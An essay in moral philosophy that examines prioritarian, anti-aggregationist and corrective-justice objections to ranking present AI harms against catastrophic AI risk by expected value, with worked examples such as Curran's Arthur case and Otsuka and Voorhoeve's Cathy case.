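# Prioritarian, rights-based and corrective-justice objections to ranking AI risks by expected value

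## Expected value and the choice between present and catastrophic AI harms

Anyone who wants to reduce the harm from artificial intelligence (AI) has to divide limited money and attention between present harms and catastrophic risks. Present harms are those that AI systems or their makers are already causing, such as a wrongful arrest after a false facial-recognition match, a death linked to a chatbot, or the unpaid use of someone's work to train a model. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI kills or permanently disempowers very many people, possibly everyone. A common way to choose between them is by expected value, which means multiplying each harm by its probability, adding the results across everyone affected, and dealing first with whichever has the larger sum. Several traditions in moral philosophy reject this procedure in whole or in part.

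The procedure rests on the idea of expected value. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If an act A can lead to outcomes with values v₁, v₂ and so on, and these have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

EV(A) = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

and a person who follows the rule picks the act with the highest figure. The philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, gives the two usual justifications. People who follow the rule can expect to do better by their own lights in the long run than people who don't, and the rule follows from certain axioms about rational preference. The long-run argument looks shaky for extinction, since nobody gets to repeat that gamble, so there the axioms have to carry most of the weight.

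Ranking risks by expected value has no built-in bias toward catastrophes. If value is measured in lives, a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is exactly as bad as one certain death. Stefánsson points out that a maximizer of expected value will even risk a disaster, however terrible, for a high enough chance of something slightly better than the status quo. Catastrophes rank above more likely harms only when the number of victims is large enough to make up for the low probability.

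Risk managers already rank risks roughly by expected value. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) note in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the international standard ISO 31000 advises organizations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood. They asked 272 experts for the probabilities such a ranking needs. Assuming no new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. Saeri and colleagues stress that the figures are averages of opinion, not measured frequencies. Any expected value calculated from them is correspondingly uncertain.

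When a decision affects more than one person, an expected-value calculation adds across people as well as across possible outcomes. Adding across people, called aggregation, combines harms or benefits to different people into one total that can outweigh another person's harm. One can accept adding across outcomes and still object to aggregation. A patient who weighs the risks of an operation adds up only her own possible outcomes, and nobody else bears the harm if it goes badly.

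### Better outcomes and right actions

In *Longtermism and aggregation* (2025), the philosopher Emma Curran distinguishes which outcome would be better from what somebody ought to do. She imagines a driverless train heading for an unconscious man. A bystander can stop the train by pulling a lever, but this will make all the passengers late. If small harms add up, making enough passengers late is a worse outcome than the man's death. Curran thinks the bystander must still pull the lever, however many passengers there are.

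One way to defend that answer is to deny that any amount of lateness could be worse than a death, which is a claim about which outcome is better. Curran instead allows that the outcome might be better if the passengers are on time and the man dies, but holds that the bystander would still be wrong to bring it about. A critic who takes Curran's approach to AI can accept all of the arithmetic about catastrophic risk and still deny that it determines anyone's duty.

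Philosophers who resist aggregation tend to start from claims. A claim is one person's moral demand to be helped or spared harm, and it is stronger the more that person stands to lose. Curran and some others call it a "complaint". Claims compete when no option satisfies them all.

Uncertainty complicates this because a claim can be measured at two points. Judging an act ex ante means looking at each person's prospects before anyone knows how things will turn out. Judging it ex post means looking at how people fare in each possible final outcome, including people who can be described only by their fate, such as "whoever would die without the vaccine". Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, gives an example in which the two methods disagree. Bernard has a deadly disease and needs five doses of a medicine to survive. The same five doses would vaccinate five healthy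 people, exactly one of whom will otherwise catch the disease. Either use saves about one life, so their expected values are about equal. Ex ante, Bernard has much the strongest claim, since he faces near-certain death and each of the others faces a one-in-five risk. Ex post, the claims are equal, because one person dies whichever use is chosen. If there were only a 60 percent chance that one of the five would fall ill, Curran would discount that person's ex post claim by 40 percent.

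### Ten patients or a hundred million small risks

Curran's main case applies these ideas to AI. Arthur, a philanthropist, can pay to treat ten patients who will certainly die without treatment and almost certainly live with it, or he can give the same money to AI security research. The 100 million people in a country face a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe within their lifetimes, and his donation to the research would halve that risk.

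Without the research, the expected number of deaths from AI is 100,000,000 × 0.000001 = 100. The donation removes half of it:

100,000,000 × 0.0000005 = 50 expected lives saved

against ten for the treatment. A donor who maximizes expected value therefore funds the research, with 40 expected lives to spare. The verdict is fairly robust, too. Arthur's advisers would have to have overstated the effect of his donation fivefold before the two options tied. Nor does it matter to the sum whether the 100 million face their risks independently, so that about a hundred of them would die, or all together, so that almost certainly nobody dies and just possibly everybody does.

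Curran built the case as a small model of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate what people do now. But everyone in it could be alive today, so it is just as useful for a dispute about present people. It is a less exact model of present AI harms, because no AI company made the ten patients sick and Arthur owes them nothing that he doesn't owe to any stranger. This isolates the question of numbers but leaves out who caused the harm.

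### The case for adding

A standard objection to aggregation is that it ignores the separateness of persons, because nobody suffers the total and so the total cannot ground a claim. Chappell (2025), in *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons*, argues that separate people have independent value, so five people being tortured to death is five times worse than one, other things equal. A view on which the other four add nothing would seem to treat them as interchangeable with the first. Curran, a critic of aggregation, still thinks it appropriate to add up the claims of ten people facing quadriplegia and weigh them against the claim of one person facing death.

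Small risks also add up. Suppose Arthur's country faces a thousand separate dangers, each with a one-in-a-million chance of killing any given citizen. A government that dismissed each danger as too small per person to compete with a patient's claim would leave about 100,000 expected deaths unaddressed. To recognize that total, someone has to add the risks together at some stage.

Advocates of catastrophe prevention have often made the sum much larger by counting people who do not exist yet. Curran cites an estimate by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that the expected number of future people is at least 100 trillion. Critics such as AlgorithmWatch have this version of the argument in mind. Its *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) describes a worldview that gives the probability of extinction more weight than building a hospital. However, the aggregative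 case does not need to count future people, and it is stronger when it leaves them out.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, object that a government acting on the longtermist argument would impose extreme burdens on its citizens for minuscule cuts in risk, and would lose their support. They instead use the ordinary cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Drawing on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord (10 percent for AI over the next hundred years, 3 percent for engineered pandemics, 5 percent for nuclear war), they put the combined risk at about 1.85 percent per decade. That gives the average American roughly a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, about ten times the chance of dying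 in a car accident.

They then propose a package that includes prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms-control work and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They price the benefit using the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. The lowest figure in the US Department of Transportation's range is $7 million.

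| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in each American's risk of death | 0.1 points × 5/9 (at least 5 billion dead out of fewer than 9 billion) | about 0.055 points |
| Expected American lives saved | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value of those lives | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today, if the benefit arrives only after ten years | discounted at 7% a year | $646 billion |
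| Part that goes to Americans already alive | about 80% | $517 billion |

So the package's benefits exceed its costs even without counting benefits to foreigners and future generations. Under the assumptions Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic (a risk reduction of half a percentage point, $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate), the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

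The weakest part of the calculation is the estimate that the package would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking the reader to imagine a great many worlds that fit present evidence and accept that the package would avert a catastrophe in one out of a thousand of them. This is a judgment rather than a measurement, although in the conservative version of the calculation the package would still break even at about 0.06 points. The calculation also pools three dangers, and AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost, so it cannot by itself show how much to spend on AI.

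*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) applies expected value to AI alone. The economist Charles Jones starts with the $10 million that policymakers assign to a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. How much a society should spend also depends on how well the spending works. Jones's rough formula multiplies the percentage fall in extinction risk from a 1 percent rise in spending (he suggests at least 0.01) by the risk itself (say 1 percent) and by the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption (about 180). The result is 0.018, or roughly 1.8 percent of GDP. In his fuller model, which also gives no weight to future generations, spending at least 1 percent of GDP every year is worthwhile in most scenarios. The exceptions are mainly scenarios in which the risk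 is low and spending does little to reduce it.

These arguments differ from Arthur's choice in who bears the burden. When a government funds safety through general taxation, the people who pay are mostly the people whose risk falls, and each might reasonably accept the bargain for herself. Arthur's ten patients bear the entire burden of his research grant and get nothing back. Cost-benefit analysis is therefore easiest to defend when no particular person has to lose very much. It loses that advantage if the money comes from programs that keep identifiable people alive, and Shulman and Thornley list cuts to medical care among the burdens that would make a strongly longtermist policy unacceptable to voters.

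### Disputed facts and disputed sums

In public the two camps argue about facts at least as much as about ethics. Branko Marcetic, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), writes that there is no need to wait for a possible AI catastrophe because the havoc is already visible. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), calls claims of existential risk overblown and accuses technology executives of lobbying to escape liability under existing laws. Others add that talk of extinction diverts attention from present victims. The AI researcher David Krueger, in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), argues that human extinction may be more likely than not, calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI, and holds that other efforts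 at resilience "are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". Someone who shared Gebru's view of the probabilities could maximize expected value and still put present harms first. The moral objections are needed to defend that priority only when the person raising them grants that preventing catastrophe has the higher expected value.

The three objections challenge different parts of the expected-value ranking. Prioritarians still add up benefits, but they give a benefit more moral weight the worse off its recipient is. This would reverse the verdict in Arthur's case only if a life saved among the ten patients counted more than five times as much as an expected life saved among the 100 million. Prioritarianism is usually a claim about which outcome is better, so a prioritarian can still choose the option with the highest weighted total.

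Critics of aggregation limit when claims can be added across people. The strictest never allow it. They compare one patient who faces certain death with one citizen whose risk falls by one in two million, regardless of how many citizens there are. Defenders of partial aggregation let weaker claims add up against a stronger one, but only if each is strong enough to be relevant to it. For example, cases of paralysis can count against a death, but train delays can't. Curran argues that Arthur must treat the ten on either version.

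Defenders of rights and of corrective justice deny that any sum, however weighted or trimmed, settles what Arthur should do. Many of them accept constraints, which are moral bars on doing something to a person even when doing it would prevent greater harm. No constraint applies to Arthur in the original case, because he is only deciding whom to help with his own money. One would apply if the research could go ahead only if he took the patients' medicine by force. In another version of the case, the ten are dying because his own company knowingly sold them a dangerous product. The totals are still 50 and ten in both versions, but in the second, corrective justice, which requires a wrongdoer to repair the loss caused to a particular victim, gives the ten a claim on Arthur that they do not have on any other donor with the same money.

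## Priority to the worse off, judged by prospects or by outcomes

Derek Parfit, who named prioritarianism in a 1991 lecture, used a comparison with altitude to explain why it gives extra weight to benefiting the worse off. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Prioritarians likewise think that how much a benefit to someone matters depends on how well off she is, whether or not anyone else is doing better.

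Otsuka and Voorhoeve, in *Equality versus Priority*, a handbook chapter from 2018, break the view into three claims. Every extra unit of well-being a person gains adds moral value, but less than the unit before it. How much it adds does not depend on how other people fare. And people ought to maximize the total. In symbols, a prioritarian ranks outcomes by

V = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

where w₁ is the first person's well-being, w₂ the second's and so on, and g is increasing and concave, meaning that its graph always rises but gets steadily flatter. The second claim separates prioritarians from egalitarians, who think it bad in itself when some people are worse off than others. If a healthy girl developed the same disability as her brother, an egalitarian would have to admit that this was fairer in one respect. A prioritarian sees nothing in it but a loss.

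The square root is a convenient choice for g, but the definition doesn't require it. With this choice, losing 25 units is a moral loss of √25 − √0 = 5.00 for someone at level 25 and √100 − √75 = 1.34 for someone at level 100, so the same loss counts nearly four times as much for the worse-off person. Agmon and Hitchens (2019), in *Prioritarianism*, describe the range of possible views. At one end, g is a straight line, which gives utilitarianism, the view that only the sum of well-being matters. At the other end, no gain to the better off, however large, can justify making the worse off even slightly worse off. Most prioritarians hold a view somewhere between these two, and many of the verdicts below depend on how much priority that view gives to the worse off.

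Prioritarians still aggregate gains and losses across people. Suppose a policy takes 25 units from one person at level 25 and gives one unit each to people at level 100. A utilitarian approves once more than 25 people gain. Under square-root weighting, each gain counts for about 0.05 and the loss counts for 5, so the policy needs 101 beneficiaries. The weighting roughly quadruples the number required, but enough small gains can still justify the harm to the worse-off person. Adler, Bossert and colleagues (2025), in *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism*, note that this troubled the philosopher Roger Crisp, who helped to develop sufficientarianism in response. Sufficientarians set a threshold for having enough and never let gains above it justify losses below it.

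### Who counts as worse off

Applying this to AI requires deciding which of its victims are badly off, and that depends on the measure used. If the measure is present condition, the worst off include poorly paid workers who label training data and people jailed after a false facial-recognition match. Most people whom an AI catastrophe might kill are better off than that today. But Otsuka and Voorhoeve's numbers represent lifetime well-being, or how good a person's life is as a whole. By that measure, a healthy child who would die in a catastrophe may be the worst off of all.

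For a rough comparison, suppose each good year of life adds one unit of lifetime well-being. Someone who lives well to 80 reaches 80. A worker who lives to 70 in poverty, with each year half as good, reaches 35. A child killed at ten reaches 10. A prioritarian who looks at whole lives has to put the child first, since preventing the death would add 70 units, a large benefit, to a life that would otherwise be the worst of the three.

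A prioritarian who gives only mild priority to the worse off need not favour saving the poor before the rich. Suppose two people aged 40 would both live to 80 if rescued, one living well and the other in poverty, with each year half as good. Rescue raises the first person's lifetime well-being from 40 to 80 and the second's from 20 to 40. If g is the square root, the first rescue is worth 2.62 and the second only 1.85. Each unit of well-being counts for more when it goes to the poorer person, but she gains half as many units. The two rescues are worth the same if g is the logarithm, and the poorer person's rescue is worth more only if g is more concave than that.

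Priority to the worse off therefore differs from priority to present victims. A successful novelist may have a serious grievance if a company trained a model on her books without asking, but she is not badly off, so a prioritarian gives her loss little weight. Priority to people who are poor now is also a reason to prevent extinction as well as present harms, since extinction would kill them too.

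### Two formulas for risk

Parfit's lecture did not discuss risk, and prioritarians disagree about how to extend the formula to it. One option is to work out each person's expected well-being first and apply g to that:

Ex ante: V = g(expected w₁) + g(expected w₂) + … + g(expected wₙ)

The other is to apply g to each person's level in each possible outcome, add up the results, and only then take the expectation:

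Ex post: V = expected value of [g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)]

The order of the steps matters because g is curved. Two cases, each with 1,000 people at level 100, have the same expected loss of 100 units. In the first, one named person will certainly fall to 0. In the second, there is a 0.1 percent chance that all 1,000 will fall to 0 together.

Under the ex ante formula, the named person's fall is a loss of √100 − √0 = 10. The shared risk lowers each person's expected level from 100 to 99.9, a loss of about 0.005 per person and about 5 in all, so the certain harm to one person is about twice as bad. Under the ex post formula, the certain harm is again a loss of 10. The shared risk is a 0.1 percent chance of losing 1,000 × 10, which is an expected loss of 10, so the two are equally bad.

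| | One named person falls to 0 | 0.1% chance that all fall to 0 together | Separate 0.1% chance for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected well-being lost | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ex ante loss | 10 | about 5 | about 5 |
| Ex post loss | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The ex post formula thus gives no extra weight to concentrated harm. Both it and the ex ante formula also give the same result whether people share a risk or face it separately. Yet there is a 63 percent chance that at least one person will be harmed if the risks are separate, and a 99.9 percent chance that nobody will be harmed if the risk is shared.

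The advantage that the ex ante formula gives the named person depends on how far she falls. Level 0 on Otsuka and Voorhoeve's scale is a life no better for the person who lives it than never having existed, and an adult who dies in mid-life after many good years ends up above that. If the victims fell from 100 to 50 instead, the certain harm would be a loss of 2.93 and the shared risk a loss of 2.50, so the first loss would be about a sixth larger than the second, rather than twice as large. The advantage also depends on her being almost certain to be harmed, so a present victim whom nobody can yet pick out of a large crowd does not have it.

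### One child or two

Otsuka and Voorhoeve reject both formulas, and their best-known argument is against the ex post one. It starts from a case by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which a parent has to move with two teenagers, Ann and Ben, either to the city or to a suburb. Ben will soon develop a serious disability, and only the city has the treatment that would ease it. Ann is healthy and would flourish in the suburb.

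| | Ann (healthy) | Ben (disabled) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 60 | 39 | 99 |
| Suburb | 70 | 30 | 100 |

A utilitarian chooses the suburb. Nagel chose the city, and with the square root a prioritarian agrees, by 13.99 to 13.84.

Now suppose there is only one child, Cathy, who has a 50 percent chance of developing the disability, and the parent has to move before finding out. Cathy would fare like Ann if she stays healthy and like Ben if she does not. Her expected well-being is 50 in the suburb and 49.5 in the city. Otsuka and Voorhoeve measure well-being so that a rational person who cares only about her own interests always prefers the higher expectation, so the suburb is the better bet for Cathy. An ex post prioritarian must still choose the city (7.00 to 6.92), against the interests of the only person whose well-being is at stake.

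If the parent chooses the suburb and Cathy turns out to be disabled, the parent can tell her that it was the best choice for her on the information available. Nobody could say this to Ben, because the suburb was never in his interest. Otsuka and Voorhoeve argue that ex post prioritarians ignore the unity of the individual by applying to a single person a rule that suits conflicts between different people. This is the opposite of the mistake that the separateness-of-persons objection attributes to utilitarians, who are accused of treating a whole society like one big individual. A cautious parent might prefer the city for Cathy and could still accept Otsuka and Voorhoeve's objection, agreeing that it is harder to justify gambling with Ben's welfare for Ann's benefit than with Cathy's for her own. The ex post formula gives the two gambles the same weight.

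Algander and Reisner (2016), in *Prioritarianism and Single-Person Cases*, think that the argument begs the question by assuming that morality and self-interest coincide when only one person is involved, which ex post prioritarians deny. They also question the survey evidence in an earlier paper by Otsuka and Voorhoeve. People who imagined having an equal chance of a slight or a very severe impairment tended to be indifferent between a treatment for the slight one and a treatment for the severe one. When they chose a treatment for a group in which half would develop each impairment, they preferred to help the worse off. Algander and Reisner object that the first answer may show only what people think is good for themselves, which no prioritarian disputes.

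Agmon and Hitchens argue that a prioritarian can value autonomy as well as well-being, and so has a reason to choose for Cathy as she would choose for herself. This reason does not apply to two children with conflicting interests. Otsuka and Voorhoeve had tried to rule out this argument by making the child too young to have settled preferences. Agmon and Hitchens answer that if we know nothing about her preferences, we can say what is good for her only by consulting a list of objectively good things, and many prioritarians reject such lists. Porter's *In Defence of the Priority View* (2012) allows that prioritarians may disregard the unity of the individual, but argues that their view is a plausible response to the separateness of persons.

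Others defend the ex post formula as sensible caution on someone else's behalf. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2016), in *Priority or Equality for Possible People?*, reply that caution makes sense for money because an extra dollar does less for a person the more she already has. A scale of well-being already reflects this. If Cathy herself would rationally accept the gamble, it is hard to see why a stranger should be more cautious for her than she would be. That reply seems right on the scale they use.

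The dispute over Cathy matters for catastrophic risk because a danger that everyone shares resembles hers. Otsuka and Voorhoeve imagine two children, Helen and Isaac, who will either both be disabled or both be healthy. Neither child gains at the other's expense, so Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the parent should choose the suburb, as for Cathy. Extinction is close to the extreme case of a shared fate, since no one survives to benefit from other people's deaths. If Otsuka and Voorhoeve are right, a shared risk of extinction should count according to each person's expected loss, without the extra weight that the ex post formula adds.

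The ex ante formula gives the right answer in Cathy's case but the wrong one for Frank and Gwyneth. Each has a 50 percent chance of being disabled, and the parent knows that exactly one of them will be. Both have better prospects in the suburb, so an ex ante prioritarian moves there. Yet the parent knows the move will leave one child at 70 and the other at 30, just as with Ann and Ben. Parfit later proposed a hybrid that gives priority both to people with poor prospects and to people who end up badly off. Otsuka and Voorhoeve consider it the best of the three prioritarian views, but it still treats Frank and Gwyneth's case exactly like Helen and Isaac's.

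### Choices that are better for everyone in prospect

The suburb is the better prospect for both Frank and Gwyneth. It is therefore the better option according to ex ante Pareto, the economists' principle that one option is better than another if it gives every person higher expected well-being. Ex post prioritarians have to reject this principle. Alexandrie (2023) explains in *Must Prioritarians be Antiegalitarian?* that, by a result going back to the economist John Harsanyi, every prioritarian who ranks risky options by the standard axioms of expected utility has to reject it. Ex ante prioritarians can keep the principle in a one-off choice like this, but they then choose the suburb even though, by their own ranking of outcomes, the city is better whichever child turns out to be disabled.

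Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue that ex ante Pareto is the principle to give up. They use the example of a 2009 decision by the US Preventive Services Task Force, which recommended against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49 because it judged that, for each woman, the expected harms of testing modestly outweighed the expected benefits. But routine screening would have considerably benefited the women with undiagnosed cancer, who would otherwise be among the worst off.

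They imagine two boys, Adam and Bill, who will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them both with one of two medicines. The first leaves both with considerably impaired sight (a level of 0.8). The second fully restores one boy's sight (1) and leaves the other's severely impaired (0.65), with each boy equally likely to be the one cured. The second medicine gives each boy an expected level of 0.825, so ex ante Pareto favors it.

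Teresa could tell each boy that she had gambled for his sake. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that the gamble looks good for both boys only because nobody knows who will lose. If she knew whether Adam or Bill would lose, she would choose the first medicine for that boy's sake. She already knows that she would choose it in either case, so they argue that it would be irrational not to choose it now.

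The argument assumes that Teresa gives the worse off enough weight to prefer 0.8 for both boys to 1 for one and 0.65 for the other. If she ranked the outcomes by the sum of their square roots, she would narrowly prefer the unequal one (1.81 against 1.79). In the mammogram case, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that doctors act partly as agents of their patients and should not advise a woman to do something she can expect to be bad for her. But they argue that public officials are also responsible for fair distribution, so a slight expected benefit to each woman is not enough to justify a policy.

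Some AI products may raise the same problem. Suppose a chatbot gives each of its million users a small expected benefit but will foreseeably drive about ten of them to suicide. The company could truthfully say that the product was a good bet for everyone. On Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's reasoning, this is a poor defense. If a regulator could protect the ten only by withdrawing the product, and would do so on learning who they were, whoever they turned out to be, it should withdraw the product before it knows their names. The ex ante formula gives these victims no extra priority, because beforehand each of them is one user among a million with good prospects.

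Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument against ex ante Pareto gives no reason to override people's expected interests when the risk is extinction. They say that it has no force when everyone's fortunes rise and fall together. If Teresa knew that a shared gamble would turn out well, she would take it, and if she knew that it would turn out badly, she would refuse, so she cannot tell in advance what full information would recommend. The argument does apply to scattered harms with unknown victims, including catastrophes that would kill some people and enrich others.

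### Ord's counterexample

In 2015 the philosopher Toby Ord extended the objection with a case in which ex post prioritarians choose an option that gives everyone worse prospects and is also more unequal. Alexandrie presents the case as a coin toss that decides the well-being of two people.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gamble | 4 and 4 | 100 and 100 | 52 and 52 |
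| Safe option | 36 and 49 | 36 and 49 | 36 and 49 |

The shared gamble has the higher expected total, gives both people better prospects and keeps them equal whatever happens. With the square root, however, the ex post formula gives it ½ × (2 + 2) + ½ × (10 + 10) = 12, and the safe option 6 + 7 = 13. The curve in g gives extra weight to the worse-off person within each outcome. It also gives extra weight to bad outcomes relative to good ones, which makes the formula averse to risk, so it ranks the safe option higher.

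Matthew Adler and Nils Holtug, who both defend prioritarianism, doubt that Ord's case adds much to the conflict with ex ante Pareto, since prioritarians do not value equality for its own sake. Alexandrie thinks they dismiss the case too quickly. Many people became prioritarians because they preferred more equal distributions and wanted to explain that preference without valuing equality achieved by making people worse off. They should therefore worry about a formula that favors more inequality even when it is worse for everyone.

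Alexandrie's answer is to keep the prioritarian ranking of outcomes and remove the aversion to risk. For each outcome, find the level that would be just as good if everyone had it. Economists call this the equally distributed equivalent. Then take the expected value of those levels:

V = expected value of g⁻¹[(g(w₁) + … + g(wₙ)) ÷ n]

where g⁻¹ undoes g, so that it squares a number if g takes the square root. The safe option is as good as giving both people ((6 + 7) ÷ 2)² = 42.25. The shared gamble gives both people either 4 or 100, so its value is 52, and it wins. Alexandrie proves that this version never falls into Ord's trap, whatever the shape of g.

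Some theorists deny that Alexandrie's formula is still prioritarian. Suppose a coin toss decides how well off two people will be. In the first case, both end at 0 or both end at 1. In the second, one ends at 0 and the other at 1. Each person has an even chance of either level in both cases, so the philosopher David McCarthy argues that a true prioritarian should be indifferent between them. Alexandrie's formula, with the square root, gives the first case 0.5 and the second 0.25. Alexandrie replies that one can prefer the first case without caring about inequality, because it offers a chance that nobody ends up badly off. Otsuka and Voorhoeve defend a similar use of the equally distributed equivalent as a kind of egalitarianism.

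The repair has another drawback. Adler and colleagues prove that the additive ex post formula follows from a short list of axioms, one of which is that a choice should not depend on people whose prospects are the same under either option. The repaired formula satisfies the other axioms, so it must violate this one. As a result, the right policy for one group can depend on how well off unaffected bystanders are.

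In the example of the 1,000 people, the repaired formula again gives more weight to the named victim's certain fall than to the shared risk. Her fall lowers the equally distributed equivalent from 100 to 99.8, while the 0.1 percent chance that all fall together lowers its expected value only to 99.9, half as much. Separate risks for each person count almost exactly as much as the certain harm. Of the three ways to lose 100 expected units, the formula therefore rates a small chance of ruin for everybody as the least bad. This fits Otsuka and Voorhoeve's view that nobody has a competing claim when everyone's fate is the same, but people who fear extinction more than scattered deaths with the same expected toll will find it perverse.

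### People who may never exist

The formulas so far assume a fixed list of people, but AI policy may affect who is born. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey begin with cases in which the number of people stays the same. Either Ann or Bob will come into existence, with equal probability. Someone can choose now between a policy that would give whichever of them exists a well-being of 60 and one that would give Ann 40 if she exists or Bob 80 if he does. They give global warming as a real example of this kind, because the amount of warming will affect which people are born as well as how well they live.

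Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey think one should clearly choose 60 for whoever exists. A utilitarian is indifferent, since both options have an expected total of 60. An egalitarian who objects only to inequality between actual people finds none here, because only one of the two people will ever live. An ex post prioritarian favors 60 for whoever exists (7.75 against 7.63 if the value of a life is the square root of its well-being). An ex ante prioritarian must first define the prospects of a merely possible person. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey propose using the well-being she can expect if she exists, and they combine this with how her life actually goes. But they prefer an egalitarian view that uses the same two measures, because the prioritarian view still sometimes requires a choice against the interests of the only person affected.

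Extinction is harder to assess because it changes how many people there will be. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, considers a version of prioritarianism that adds up g(w) for everyone who ever lives, where w is a person's well-being and g(0) = 0. Because g is concave, a life at −10 subtracts more from the total than a life at +10 adds. Prioritarians who accept this version must therefore be more pessimistic about the future than utilitarians who add up well-being itself.

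The square root does not work for negative numbers, but g(w) = 1 − e^(−w/50) does. With this function, a life at +50 adds 0.63 and a life at −50 subtracts 1.72. If every future life were at one of these two levels, a utilitarian would welcome humanity's survival as long as more than half were good, while a prioritarian would need more than about 73 percent to be good. Above that proportion, the prioritarian total still grows with the number of future people. For someone who accepts the estimate of 100 trillion future lives and expects nearly all of them to go well, those lives will dominate a prioritarian calculation almost as easily as a utilitarian one.

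How much the present should give up for the future also depends on whether priority goes to those with worse prospects or those with worse outcomes. Adler and Treich (2016), in *Consumption, Risk and Prioritarianism*, study a planner who divides a cake of unknown size between two generations, giving the earlier one a definite slice and the later one whatever remains. A utilitarian planner leaves extra as a precaution, and under standard assumptions this makes the later generation better off in expectation. An ex ante prioritarian gives the earlier generation more than the utilitarian does, because the utilitarian division leaves it with the poorer prospects. An ex post prioritarian worries about the outcomes in which the cake turns out to be small, and usually saves more than the utilitarian.

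### When priority changes the ranking

Priority makes less difference than one might hope in Arthur's choice between ten dying patients and research that saves 50 lives in expectation. Suppose that everyone involved would reach level 100 if they survived and 0 if they died, and that g is the square root.

| | Treating the ten | Funding the research | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected well-being | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 |
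| Ex ante priority | 100 | 250 | 2.5 |
| Ex post priority | 100 | 500 | 5 |
| Equally distributed equivalent, everyone shares the risk | about 2,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 |

The research comes out ahead on every line. Ex ante, g has to be much steeper to reverse the result, with an exponent below one-fifth if g is a power of w. With the fifth root, losing 25 units from level 25 would count more than thirteen times as much as losing them from level 100, compared with nearly four times for the square root. The repaired formula has the same tipping point when everyone shares the risk. On the ex post formula, no g, however steep, can favour the ten, because each death counts the same and the research prevents five times as many. That formula might still favour the ten if they were children and most of the others were old.

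Many present AI harms are not deaths, and for these harms poverty counts for more. Suppose that 1,000 poor workers at level 25 each lose 5 units, and that 1,000 richer people at level 100 do too. Each group loses 5,000 units in total, but if we take the square root of each person's level before adding, the workers' loss is 528 and the richer people's is 253. A prioritarian therefore has a clear reason to protect the livelihoods of the poor before the comforts of the rich.

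That reason nearly disappears if the alternative is a risk of death. Fifty expected deaths among people at level 100 also amount to a loss of 5,000 units, and under the ex post formula their weighted loss is 500, slightly less than the workers' 528. This is because a person who falls from 100 to 0 loses her last units of well-being from a very low level, and a prioritarian weights those heavily too. Under the ex ante formula, if the 50 deaths are spread as tiny risks over a large population, their weighted loss is only 250, about half the workers' loss, so the workers take priority.

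Some catastrophes would mainly harm people who are already badly off, and giving priority to the worse off strengthens the case for preventing them. If a famine or war that AI helped to start killed mainly people at level 25, each unit they lost would count twice as much as a unit lost by someone who died at level 100. But Adler and colleagues note that neither version of prioritarianism treats a tiny chance of severe deprivation as a major concern, whereas their ex post version of sufficientarianism does. Even that view does not put catastrophe ahead of present victims, because a person whom an AI system ruins today may also fall below the threshold.

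Prioritarianism favors present victims most clearly when they are poor, the harm to them is nearly certain, and one judges by prospects (ex ante). It favors preventing catastrophe when one adds up weighted outcomes (ex post) and the catastrophe would leave more people very badly off or kill mainly the young. Cathy's case and Ord's gamble are harder for the ex post formula to handle, while the case of Frank and Gwyneth is harder for the ex ante formula. A critic of expected value who uses prioritarianism to defend present victims will usually need the ex ante formula or Alexandrie's repair, and in a case like Arthur's will also need a very steep g.

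## Whether more expected deaths count for more

Prioritarians change how much each loss counts, but they still add the losses up. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, objects to adding losses at all, even when every loss is a death. He imagines owning a lifesaving drug that six strangers need. One of them, David, needs all of it, and each of the other five needs only a fifth. Most people think the owner should save the five. Taurek would toss a coin to give each of the six a 50 percent chance of living, and he would do the same if the choice were between one person and fifty.

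Taurek's main argument is that no one would suffer a loss five times as large as David's, because each of the five would lose as much as David would. When someone tells David that five deaths would be worse than his own, Taurek has him ask, "Worse for whom?" Taurek would save five objects from a burning house rather than one equally valuable object, because the five together are worth more to him. But he cares about a person's death because of what it means to that person, and David's death would mean no less to him if he were the only one to die.

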